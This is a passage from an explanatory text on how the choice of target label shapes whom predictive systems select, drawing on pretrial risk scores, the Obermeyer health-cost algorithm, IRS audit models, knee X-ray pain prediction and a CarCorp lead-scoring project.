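# Label and Measurement Choices in Predictive Decision Systems

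## Constructs, labels and features: the terms and a first example

A predictive decision system is software that sorts people by a forecast about them, to help an organisation decide whom to help, check, investigate or detain. Hospitals use these systems to pick patients for extra care, and courts use them to advise judges on release before trial. Child-welfare agencies use them to choose which reports to follow up with a visit, and tax and benefit offices use them to choose which files an official should review. To build such a system, developers search the records of past cases for facts that tended to come before a certain outcome. The system then applies the pattern to new people.

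In most of these settings, the organisation wants to know something that no database records, such as a person's need for care, danger to others or intent to cheat. Social scientists call this a *construct*. Since developers cannot train a system on a construct, they train it on a recorded outcome, such as a hospital bill, an arrest or a missed hearing, which is called the *label* or target variable. Any recorded quantity that stands in for a construct is a *proxy* for it. A system can predict its label very well and still rank people badly by the construct.

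### From past records to a decision

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that advises US judges on pretrial release, is convenient to analyze because its formula fits on a page. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, originally built the PSA from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*.

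Some entries in records like these describe what the court knew on the day of the decision, such as a pending charge or an earlier conviction. These are the *features*, the inputs the model uses to make its prediction. Other entries describe what happened afterwards, and one of these becomes the label. Training searches for the weighting of the features that best reproduces the labels in the old cases. The trained model applies that weighting to a new person's features to produce a score.

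The PSA uses four of its nine features to calculate its score for missing court, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A pending charge, an earlier conviction and a missed court date more than two years old each add 1 point. One missed date within the past two years adds 2 points, and two or more add 4. The total, between 0 and 7, converts to a score from 1 to 6. Someone with a pending charge and an old conviction who has never missed court has 2 points and a score of 3. Someone with no pending charge or earlier conviction who missed two hearings last year has 4 points and a score of 4. The PSA uses past missed hearings as features to predict the label, a future missed hearing, so any errors in how courts record missed hearings affect both the features and the label.

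Someone has to decide what response each score leads to. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, in *How the PSA Works*, advises courts to use the scores with a matrix of release conditions that each locality develops for itself. When the response is in short supply, capacity often sets the cut-off. Suppose a pretrial office can supervise 150 of the next 1,000 people whom judges release. Its staff rank these people by score, highest first, and supervise the first 150. If the office hires two more officers, the cut-off drops, even though nobody's risk has changed. Under this rule, a person's place in the ranking matters more than the exact forecast. With 150 places, a change of label that moves someone from 160th to 140th means that the office will supervise that person.

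### Failure to appear

The PSA predicts failure to appear from those four features. Under the tool's definition, a failure to appear occurs when a person misses a pretrial hearing and the court responds with a warrant or similar order. A rule like this, which turns a construct into something a clerk can record and count, is an *operationalisation*.

Judges and lawyers tend to call the construct "flight risk". *Defining Flight Risk* (Gouldin, 2018) separates people who miss court into three groups: those who leave the jurisdiction, those who stay but actively hide, and those whose absence causes the court little trouble and who would often have come with a reminder or a lift. Gouldin surveyed the risk tools in use and found that none measured flight. Their data had the same entry for someone who missed a bus to court as for someone who fled the state.

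The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Felony Defendants in Large Urban Counties, 2009* (2013) reports that 17% of released felony defendants in the 75 largest US counties missed at least one court date. Most of them came back: 13% of all released defendants missed court but returned within the year, and 3% were still missing when it ended. "Still missing after a year" is a rough proxy for flight, since it excludes people who fled but were back in custody within a month and includes people nobody looked for. But it is a defensible alternative to counting every missed court date. Of released defendants charged with motor vehicle theft, 28% missed court, compared with 5% of those charged with murder. If the label is any missed court date, the alleged car thieves are more than five times the risk. If it is still being missing after a year, both groups are at 5%, because none of the murder defendants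 who missed court came back. The 5% for murder defendants is imprecise because there were few of them in the data. *Target multiplicity* is the extent to which equally defensible labels select different people.

A randomised trial shows how much of the broad label comes from forgetting. In *Automated Reminders Reduce Incarceration for Missed Court Dates*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 5,709 clients of a Californian public defender's office to receive either text-message reminders or none. Judges issued warrants at the first court date against 12.1% of clients without reminders and 9.7% of clients with them. A text message would do little to deter someone intent on fleeing, so roughly a fifth of the warrants in the control group probably reflected forgetfulness or confusion.

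The other four fifths are not necessarily flight either. Magnuson, Dezember and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Court Absence and Reframing "Failure to Appear"*, collected 50 interviews with people in Lake County, Illinois, whom police had jailed for missing court. They cited transport barriers most often, including bus connections that did not line up. One woman logged on to a video hearing, could not find her name on the list of cases and left, and the court issued a warrant. The interviews show some of the reasons behind a recorded failure to appear, but not how common each one is, because the sample is small and nearly all of it came from people in custody who had a public defender and a motive to give a sympathetic account.

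The label also depends on judges' practices and state rules, so two defendants who behave identically can receive opposite labels. *Court Nonappearance and New Case Filings* (Kennedy, Blair and Wosje, 2022) describes some judges who issue a warrant at once, others who wait until the end of the day, and others who allow a grace period. According to the R Street Institute's *Addressing Court No-Shows Effectively*, Mississippi and South Dakota count a person as absent even if they turn up later the same day, while Georgia, Nebraska and Oklahoma allow extra days or excuse the absence.

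This example illustrates several terms. If the construct is flight, the label is wrong for a defendant who missed court because they missed the bus. This mismatch between the label and the truth is a *label error*. If such errors fall more often on one group, such as people in a district with poor bus service, the result is *label bias*. Magnuson and colleagues report that in Lake County, Black residents accounted for 49% of 98 warrants for missed court in early 2020 and 7% of the adult population. That gap is a reason to look for label bias but doesn't prove it, since the gap also reflects who faced charges in the first place. *Selective labels* are outcomes that exist only for people who received a certain decision. For example, the records hold no appearance label for people whom a judge keeps in jail, because they have no chance to miss court. *Decision dependency* occurs when an office's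 own actions, such as sending reminders, change the outcomes in its records.

Several arguments favour the broad label. Gouldin, a critic of it, concedes that even minor absences waste the time of courts and lawyers. Missed hearings are also easy to record, whereas few records separate flight from other absences. A label that applies to 17% of people also gives a model far more positive examples than one that applies to 3%. Magnuson and colleagues worry that a formal split between wilful and non-wilful absence could penalise the poorest defendants, some of whom knowingly skip court to keep a job or a place in a shelter.

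How well failure to appear works as a label depends largely on what the court does with the score. For an office deciding who should get a reminder or a bus pass, failure to appear is close to the construct of interest. A judge deciding whom to jail as a flight risk needs a narrower construct. The Illinois General Assembly's *725 ILCS 5/110-1* makes this distinction in law. It defines wilful flight as intentional conduct meant to thwart the judicial process, and provides that isolated missed hearings are not, on their own, evidence of a risk of wilful flight.

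### Testing a measurement: reliability and seven kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before programmers did. Anxiety and intelligence are constructs, so a test of either has no gold standard to check it against. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that psychologists must therefore ask whether test scores behave as the theory of the trait predicts. They used the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a measurement captures the intended construct. Samuel Messick later argued that the consequences of using a test are also part of its validity.

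The question reached machine learning partly through discrimination law. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016, first posted in 2014), Barocas and Selbst argued that systems built on past data can reproduce earlier prejudice without any programmer intending it. In testimony to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, they listed defining the problem first among the steps at which discrimination can enter. An employer who wants "good" employees has to choose a measure, such as sales, speed or years of service, and each choice favours different applicants. Barocas's lecture slides, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2016), list construct validity under the choice of target variable, next to "Type III error", a statistical term for the right answer to the wrong question.

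Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, turned these ideas into a working framework for computational systems. They begin with something as simple as height. Each reading with a ruler equals the true height plus an error:

reading = true height + error

If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. If the errors tend in one direction, taking more readings does not remove the bias. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where both sexes overstate their height but men do so more often and by more. More data from such a site would not correct this, and a comparison of men with women would overstate the average difference in height.

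Random error reduces a measure's *reliability*, which is the extent to which repeated measurement gives the same result while the construct stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach give an example of low reliability from the value-added models that many US school districts use to rate teachers. These models use changes in pupils' test scores as a proxy for teacher effectiveness. Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, received 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His effectiveness may have changed, but a real change of 90 points is very unlikely in such an experienced teacher. Because this is only one case, a proper check would compare the scores of all the teachers in a district across years.

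A measure can be reliable without being valid. Two clerks who go through the same court files will agree on how many warrants there were, but the count may still be a poor measure of flight. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity. The right-hand column of the table applies each to failure to appear as a measure of flight.

| Aspect of validity | Test question | Applied to failure to appear |
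|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Broadly yes: people who flee do miss court |
| Content | Does the operationalisation cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No: it also covers illness, lost letters and late buses |
| Convergent | Do the measurements agree with sound measurements of the same construct? | Compare with records of defendants whom police found in another state |
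| Discriminant | Do the measurements track some other construct more than they should? | Compare with car ownership and distance from the courthouse |
| Predictive | Do the measurements predict related facts that the operationalisation leaves out? | Check how many of those who missed court are still missing a year later |
| Hypothesis | Do the measurements support well-founded beliefs about the construct? | Flight takes money, so people with the label should be better off than other defendants |
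| Consequential | What does using the measurements do to people, and is that acceptable? | Jail after a missed bus can cost someone a job or a home |

The label fits poorly with the hypothesis row. Gouldin expects people who truly flee to be wealthier than other absentees, because flight takes resources, and also observes that relying heavily on past missed hearings most disadvantages defendants without transport or childcare. A measure of flight that singles out poor defendants is probably measuring something other than flight.

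Convergent validity, or agreement with other measurements of the same construct, is the easiest test for a flawed measurement to pass. Teacher ratings failed it in the case of Sarah Wysocki, who received a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. But agreement is weak evidence when both measurements share a flaw. Two pretrial tools trained on missed hearings will tend to agree with each other, and Jacobs and Wallach warn that this agreement gives a false sense of security. They make the same point about tools that share arrest as a label.

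On the last row, Jacobs and Wallach agree with Messick that measurements in official use shape how people understand the construct, so the consequences affect what the number means. Value-added scores fit that description, since schools that faced them began to teach to the test. One might object that a thermometer stays accurate whatever people do with the reading, but even a reader who prefers to separate accuracy from consequences will want both questions answered before a court or a school acts on the numbers.

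Validity in this framework is a matter of degree. This is realistic, but the seven questions don't settle how many poor answers should rule out a label, or whether a bad result on one question outweighs good results on the rest. Whoever is responsible for the system has to make that judgement. Researchers have since used the framework well beyond risk scores. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade the output of other language models.

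### Why accuracy on held-out data cannot test validity

In the standard test, developers train a model on part of the past records and compare its predictions with the labels in the records they held out. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training cases. But the held-out records use the same kind of label as the training records. If that label is a poor proxy, the predictions and the labels they are checked against are wrong in the same way, so the comparison cannot reveal the problem.

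Suppose that 170 of 1,000 held-out defendants missed court, and that 30 of those 170 had fled. The label is whether a defendant missed court. Model A flags exactly the 170, so its held-out accuracy is 100%. Model B flags only 60 people, the 30 who fled and 30 others who missed court. It does not flag the other 110 who missed court, so its held-out accuracy is 89%. If the models are scored on flight instead, A is wrong about the 140 people it flagged who had not fled, which makes it 86% accurate, while B is wrong about only 30 and is 97% accurate. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would choose A, the worse model for a judge who cares about flight.

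The same test can also bias the choice of label. Gouldin points out that broad categories are easier to predict, so the makers of a tool can claim more success with missed hearings than with flight. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct target variables, found that they relied heavily on predictive performance to judge whether they had framed a problem well. Jacobs and Wallach therefore distinguish predictive validity from held-out prediction. Predictive validity requires collecting a fact from outside the operationalisation.

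*Calibration*, a common test of fairness, has the same limitation. A score is calibrated if people who receive it have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. Suppose 200 city residents and 100 rural residents all have a score of 4. If 60 of the city residents and 30 of the rural residents miss court, the rate is 30% in both groups and the score is calibrated. But suppose 20 of the 60 city residents fled and only 2 of the 30 rural residents did, because most of the others from rural areas had no way to reach the courthouse. Among people with a score of 4, the rate of flight is then 10% in the city and 2% in the country. A judge who detains everyone with a 4 treats the two groups as equally likely to flee, although the city defendants are five times as likely to, and the calibration check does not detect the difference.

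## Choosing the outcome: how the label decides who is selected

An algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care had the same problem. It predicted its label, the cost of a patient's care, with well-calibrated scores, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained data that outsiders rarely get for a commercial product: the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with the patients' later health records. They could therefore train new models on other labels and see whom each one would select.

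### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

The hospital in the study ran a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The construct was need for care, and the label was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The features came from the past year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and detailed costs, but the developers left out race.

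Obermeyer and colleagues followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent their doctors background information and asked the doctors to consider the programme.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor, so the researchers also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results, which are not part of the cost label. At equal scores, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using estimates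 from earlier medical research, the researchers calculated that gaps of this size correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% for blood pressure and 30% for blood sugar.

When the researchers compared scores with costs, the racial gap nearly disappeared. At the median score, Black patients had later costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the algorithm against cost, the label it was built to predict, would have concluded that it treated the two groups alike.

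Both results can be true because equally sick patients did not cost the same. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than White patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. The gap was $1,144 after controlling for the specific conditions instead of their number. Black patients also had fewer outpatient visits and almost twice as many emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and the way doctors perceive Black patients. Their data cannot separate these reasons, but any of them would lower the cost of a sick patient's care without making the patient less sick.

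Suppose, for illustration, that White patients with four conditions cost an average of $12,000 a year and that each further condition adds $1,800, so those with five cost $13,800. If Black patients cost $1,800 less than White patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients with five conditions cost $12,000, the same as White patients with four. A model that predicted cost perfectly would give these two groups the same score, even though the Black patients have one more condition. Better data or a better algorithm would only bring the scores closer to the true costs, so neither would remove this label bias.

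### One dataset, three labels

To measure how much depended on the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, leaving race out and changing only the label. One model predicted total cost, another predicted "avoidable" cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The researchers then took the 3% of held-out patients with the highest scores from each model and calculated what share of all costs and illness those patients accounted for.

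| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, but all three did reasonably well on every outcome. The models differed much more in whom they selected. If a programme had 1,000 places, 141 would go to Black patients under the total-cost model and 267 under the chronic-conditions model. At least 126 places would therefore go to different people. The true number is probably higher, since two lists with the same racial make-up can still contain different patients. This is an example of target multiplicity, and a later section gives formal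 measures of it.

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the performance of the three models as notably similar, which is accurate for some outcomes but overstated for others. The patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for a 27% smaller share of total cost than those selected by the total-cost model. That difference would matter to an insurer that cared only about total spending. But an insurer that hoped to save money by preventing emergencies and hospital stays would lose very little by using the chronic-conditions model, because its patients accounted for 18.2% of avoidable cost, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model.

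Models trained on different labels can have similar overall accuracy and still select different people, because cost and illness are correlated across the whole population. Healthy people tend to have low costs and very sick people high ones, so any sensible label separates those two groups. Near the cut-off, people's scores are close together, and a difference of $1,801 can decide who is selected. Overall measures of accuracy give little weight to these cases.

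The same paper reports a much larger rise in the share of Black patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but this came from a different exercise. The researchers began with the commercial algorithm's ranking, in which 17.7% of patients above the 97th percentile were Black. They compared White patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it and swapped the two whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. No model produced the resulting group, and the swaps relied on health records from the year that the algorithm was supposed to predict. The 46.5% figure measures how unequal the original selection was at a given level of illness. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a hospital could expect from retraining on chronic conditions.

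### Cost, illness and benefit

Developers had practical reasons to choose cost as the label. One aim of these programmes is to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs plausibly offer the most savings. Insurance claims record costs for every insured patient in the same unit, whereas health has many dimensions and no agreed scale. The label was also standard in the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies had built similar tools.

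The chronic-conditions label also has weaknesses. A plain count gives mild arthritis the same weight as kidney failure. It also includes only diagnosed conditions, so it misses illness in people who rarely see a doctor. The cost label has a more severe form of this fault.

Care management programmes reduce some costs but raise others, which weakens the savings argument for using total cost as the label. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put patients in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. On that evidence, avoidable cost is a better label than total cost even for a hospital that cares only about money. Avoidable cost still includes some costs that the programmes cannot prevent, however, because care managers cannot prevent every emergency visit.

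A more basic objection to all three labels is that none measures how much a patient would gain from the programme. Suppose a patient with advanced heart failure will spend 20 days in hospital next year without the programme and 19 with it, while a patient with poorly controlled diabetes will spend 8 days without it and 2 with it. A label based on cost or illness will probably put the heart patient first, although the programme would save that patient one day in hospital and the diabetic patient six.

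Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding the patients who would benefit most is a difficult problem of cause and effect, and that health systems avoid it by assuming that those with the greatest needs will benefit most. No record shows how the same patient would have fared both with and without the programme. To rank patients by benefit, a hospital would have to compare similar patients inside and outside the programme, ideally after allocating some places at random. It would also have to account for how treatment changes the recorded outcomes, which a later section covers.

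The objection applies as much to the cost label as to the others, so it is no reason to keep that label. But it does limit what the experiment proves. The experiment shows that selecting patients by the cost label favoured healthier White patients over sicker Black ones, but the study did not test whether the patients selected by a different label would have gained more from the programme.

### Doctors' corrections and the industry's response

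Doctors were supposed to review everyone above the 55th percentile, but they seem to have corrected few of the algorithm's mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who actually enrolled, about 1.3% of the sample, with several simulated groups of the same size. Of the real enrollees, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn patients at random from each band of the algorithm's score, in the same numbers as it actually enrolled from that band, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. If it had instead picked the patients with the worst predicted health from each band, 26.9% would have been Black.

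The doctors' choices did little to direct places towards sicker patients in general. The patients enrolled had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, about the same as the 3.4% for the random draw, while picking by predicted health within each score band would have reached 6.4%. Doctors may have had good reasons that were not recorded in the data, such as a patient's willingness to take part, and administrative rules also affected enrolment. Still, a hospital could not rely on this kind of review to undo the effect of the label. Based on the simulation, one option short of replacing the algorithm is to keep its score bands and use a separate prediction of health to choose patients within them.

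The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients from its national data. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then changed only the label, using one that combined predictions of health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

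That is a large improvement for a change that required no new features or special fairness method. But the test favoured the new label, because the label included health and the excess in chronic conditions is itself a measure of health. The improvement would be more convincing if the label also reduced the gaps in blood pressure and blood sugar, or if there were evidence that hospitals enrolled more of the sick patients they had been missing.

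The paper did not name the product. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a health services company owned by the insurer UnitedHealth. Optum worked with the researchers on a fix but called their conclusion "misleading", as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. In a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Optum argued that cost was one of many elements in selecting patients and that the doctor's expertise was the most important. The hospital's enrolment figures are evidence against that defence, although they come from a single health system.

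The heads of New York's health and financial services departments told UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or stop using it, according to Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries all declined to comment for Scientific American's report *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

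In 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman tested its own risk models, called MARA, for racial bias, using measures similar to those in the Optum study. It pointed out that MARA does not use a patient's past costs to make predictions. But a model that leaves out past cost as a feature can still use future cost as its label. Milliman said it left out past costs to avoid inflating the scores of patients whose poor care had led them to use too many services. The Black patients in the Optum study, by contrast, received too little care for how ill they were.

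Milliman's customers also use MARA for several purposes, including setting prices and targeting help. An insurer setting a price wants to know what a patient will cost, so cost is close to the construct it wants to measure. The same score is a poor proxy when a hospital uses it to decide who needs a nurse. A vendor that sells one score for both purposes has a commercial reason to keep the cost label, and its customers have to notice that the score suits only pricing. None of these responses shows that hospitals have switched to a different label.

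### Tax audits: any underpayment or the amount owed

The care programme involved a choice between different outcomes, but tax authorities that have already settled on underpaid tax as the outcome must still choose whether to record if a person underpaid or by how much. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested both options with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), using about 72,000 audits from 2010 to 2014 of taxpayers the IRS had picked at random. Random selection avoids selective labels because the records include people the agency would not normally have audited.

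The researchers trained one random forest on a yes-or-no label, whether a taxpayer had underpaid by more than $200, and another on the amount underpaid in dollars. They ranked taxpayers by each model's predictions and simulated auditing the top 0.644% (about 1.1 million people a year), the average audit rate in those years.

| Label | Extra tax found | Audits that found no significant underpayment | Cost of the audits |
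|---|---|---|---|
| Underpaid by more than $200 (yes or no) | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Amount underpaid | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

Almost everyone the yes-or-no model selected had underpaid. But it concentrated on people with lower-middle and middle incomes and selected nobody from the top fifth of earners, even though the random audits showed that both the rate of underpayment and the average amount tended to rise with income. When the label was the amount underpaid, audits shifted strongly towards high earners and found more than three times as much unpaid tax.

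Two invented taxpayers show how this happens. Ann has a 95% chance of having underpaid by $1,000, and Bob has a 60% chance of having underpaid by $40,000. If the label is whether someone underpaid, Ann ranks higher. If the label is the amount underpaid, Bob ranks higher, because his expected underpayment is $24,000 and hers is $950. Black and colleagues suggest that high earners' underpayments are harder to predict, so a model that ranks people by their probability of underpaying selects more lower-income people.

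The researchers also tried to correct the yes-or-no model with standard fairness methods. One requires that people who underpaid face the same chance of an audit whatever their income. Imposing it during training cut the tax found from $3.05 billion to $0.69 billion, and the model still selected too few people with the highest incomes. Requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises reduced the tax found only slightly, to $3.00 billion. Changing the label achieved more than either method because the model then predicted a different outcome.

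The yes-or-no label would still put far fewer people through audits that find no significant underpayment, about 39,000 a year compared with about 262,000 under the dollar label. This matters because audits are stressful and take a lot of time. Black and colleagues leave open how each approach would affect deterrence, but if the IRS stopped checking small underpayments, more people might risk them.

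Audit costs further complicate the choice of label. The researchers put the agency's average audit spending at $125 million a year, a quarter of what the dollar-label audits would cost. When they worked down each list until that money ran out, the audits chosen with the dollar label found $2.2 billion and those chosen with the yes-or-no label found $3.7 billion. They then ranked people by expected return per dollar of audit cost. Auditing someone in the highest income group can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits, so this ranking selected low earners almost exclusively, whichever label the model used. A better label would therefore not have shifted audits toward higher earners if the agency had continued to seek the highest return per dollar spent.

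### Tax audits: credits or total tax

A tax agency also has to choose which kind of underpayment to look for. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The version published in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Elzayn and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range. The IRS does not record race, so the study used each person's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that they were Black. The two ends of the range come from two ways of using those probabilities.

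Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. The IRS keeps the details of how it selects these people for audit confidential, but public documents describe its main programme as a search for people claiming credits they are not entitled to. Elzayn and colleagues trained models on random audits of people who had claimed the credit, using either the credits overclaimed or the total tax underreported as the label. They kept the overall audit rate at its actual level of about 1.45%. The table also includes two perfect rankings, which show whom the IRS would select if it knew the true amounts in advance.

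| How people who claimed the credit were selected | Audit rate, Black | Audit rate, non-Black |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Model: credits overclaimed | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Model: total tax underreported | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Perfect ranking by credits overclaimed | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Perfect ranking by total tax underreported | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The model that predicted overclaimed credits came close to the actual audit rates, and the model that predicted total tax reversed the racial gap. Under each label, the gap ran in the same direction in the perfect ranking, so prediction errors cannot explain the reversal. Errors did widen the gap under the credit label, which was larger in the model than in the perfect ranking.

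The reversal occurred because the two labels pick out different mistakes. Overclaimed credits usually involve children. For instance, a parent may wrongly claim a child who lived elsewhere for most of the year, or someone may claim an unmarried partner's child whom they help raise, which the rules generally prohibit. In the random audits, the IRS disallowed at least one dependent on an estimated 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates among Black Americans, combined with the rules on who may claim a child, contribute to this difference.

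Most of the largest underpayments came from people with business income who reported so little of it that they appeared to qualify for the credit. These people were disproportionately non-Black. The maximum credit, which was $6,143 in 2014 for a family with three or more children, limits how much anyone can overclaim, but there is no such limit on hidden income. A label that counts only credits therefore leaves out most of what the largest underpayers owe.

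Supporters of the credit label can point to the credit's high error rate and the low cost of auditing most claimants. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the share of improper payments rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, and the average audit of a claimant takes only five hours. Elzayn and colleagues put the cost of auditing a claimant with substantial business income at $369.70, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. If the IRS switched to total tax while auditing the same number of claimants, the share with substantial business income would rise from 3% to 93%, and the cost would increase almost tenfold. They calculate that the extra tax found would still far exceed the extra cost. But the agency would need more experienced auditors, and until it had them it would probably have to audit fewer people.

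Audits of people who claim the credit cost little partly because the agency conducts most of them by post and disallows the claim if nobody replies. Black and colleagues cite research on these postal audits in which up to 75% of the people audited lost their claim because they did not respond, the letter never reached them or their reply was insufficient. Some of them may have been entitled to the money. The IRS has said it will study whether it can also check business deductions by post, which would narrow the cost gap between the two labels.

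The choice between a yes-or-no label and a dollar label had no consistent effect on the racial gap in audit rates. Elzayn and colleagues found that a yes-or-no label increased the audit rate of Black claimants relative to others when the target was total tax, and reduced it when the target was overclaimed credits. A change that moves audits towards the rich can therefore leave a racial gap in place or widen it, so an agency worried about both income and race has to check each separately.

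### Knee X-rays: the doctor's grade or the patient's pain

Labels can also come from an expert's judgement, as when developers train medical software to reproduce the grades that doctors give to scans. Radiologists commonly grade knee arthritis on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers had attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but it was also possible that the grade missed some of the damage.

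US researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays from 2,877 patients, using each patient's own pain score as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. They tested it on 1,295 other patients, among whom Black patients' pain was 10.6 points worse than other patients' on a 100-point scale. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same radiologist's grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same network score, so the grade explained only 9% of the original gap, while the network's score explained 43%.

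Stress and isolation also affect reported pain, but giving the network only the X-ray dealt with much of this problem, because it could learn only about causes of pain that leave some trace in the image. The network might still have learned to recognise a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain on that basis, so the researchers tested it within each racial group and found that it still predicted pain better than the grade did. The network explained less of the racial gap when its training data was less diverse. With all Black patients removed from the training data, it explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, compared with 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups.

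The choice of label could affect who is considered for surgery, since doctors are more likely to offer a knee replacement to patients with severe damage on an X-ray. The researchers simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible if the patient has severe pain and the X-ray shows severe arthritis. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified when severity was measured by the radiologist's grade, compared with 22% when it was measured by the network's score, with the same total number of knees rated severe.

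These figures do not show that the additional patients should have surgery. The network accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain between patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee it used. They also had no data on what would happen to patients if surgeons used its scores. Before changing its rules, a hospital would need to know whether a knee replacement relieves pain in patients with a high network score and a low grade.

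## How organisations settle on a label in practice

Researchers who study a finished system can train models on several labels and compare whom each one selects. The people who build these systems seldom do this, because they usually have time to try only one or a few labels. They also choose while they are still finding out what data they can get, what it costs and whether any model will work.

Project guides describe a tidier process than the one organisations follow in practice. CRISP-DM, the most widely adopted guide, begins with a phase called "business understanding", in which a team works out what the organisation wants and turns it into a prediction problem. It contains very little advice on how to do this. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a company that tried it and found that the staff kept redefining the problem as the project went on.

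### From a "good lead" to a credit score above 500

One of the two researchers worked as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company for six months in 2017 and conducted more than 50 interviews there. The project they describe took place at a subsidiary they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people who want to finance a car but have poor or short credit histories, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

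Staff disagreed about what lead quality meant. Some judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone accepted that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they settled on whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers have different approval rules, so the task became matching each lead to a dealer by predicting which one was most likely to approve the person. The label would be the dealers' past decisions.

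CarCorp processed close to two million leads in 2017 but had few records of what dealers had decided, because dealers gained little from reporting their decisions. The data scientists concluded that they could not train a matching model and advised the company to start collecting the missing data. Meanwhile, both teams looked for a label in the data they already had.

CarCorp had credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and those scores had improved its forecasts of who would get a loan. The scores were only rough ranges from partner firms and other sellers of leads, because US law bars CarCorp from getting exact scores from credit bureaus without each person's consent. The ranges also overlapped, since one firm might use a band from 476 to 525 and another a band from 451 to 500. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a shortcut based on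 market research and industry wisdom, which held that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan. The label became whether a person's score was above 500.

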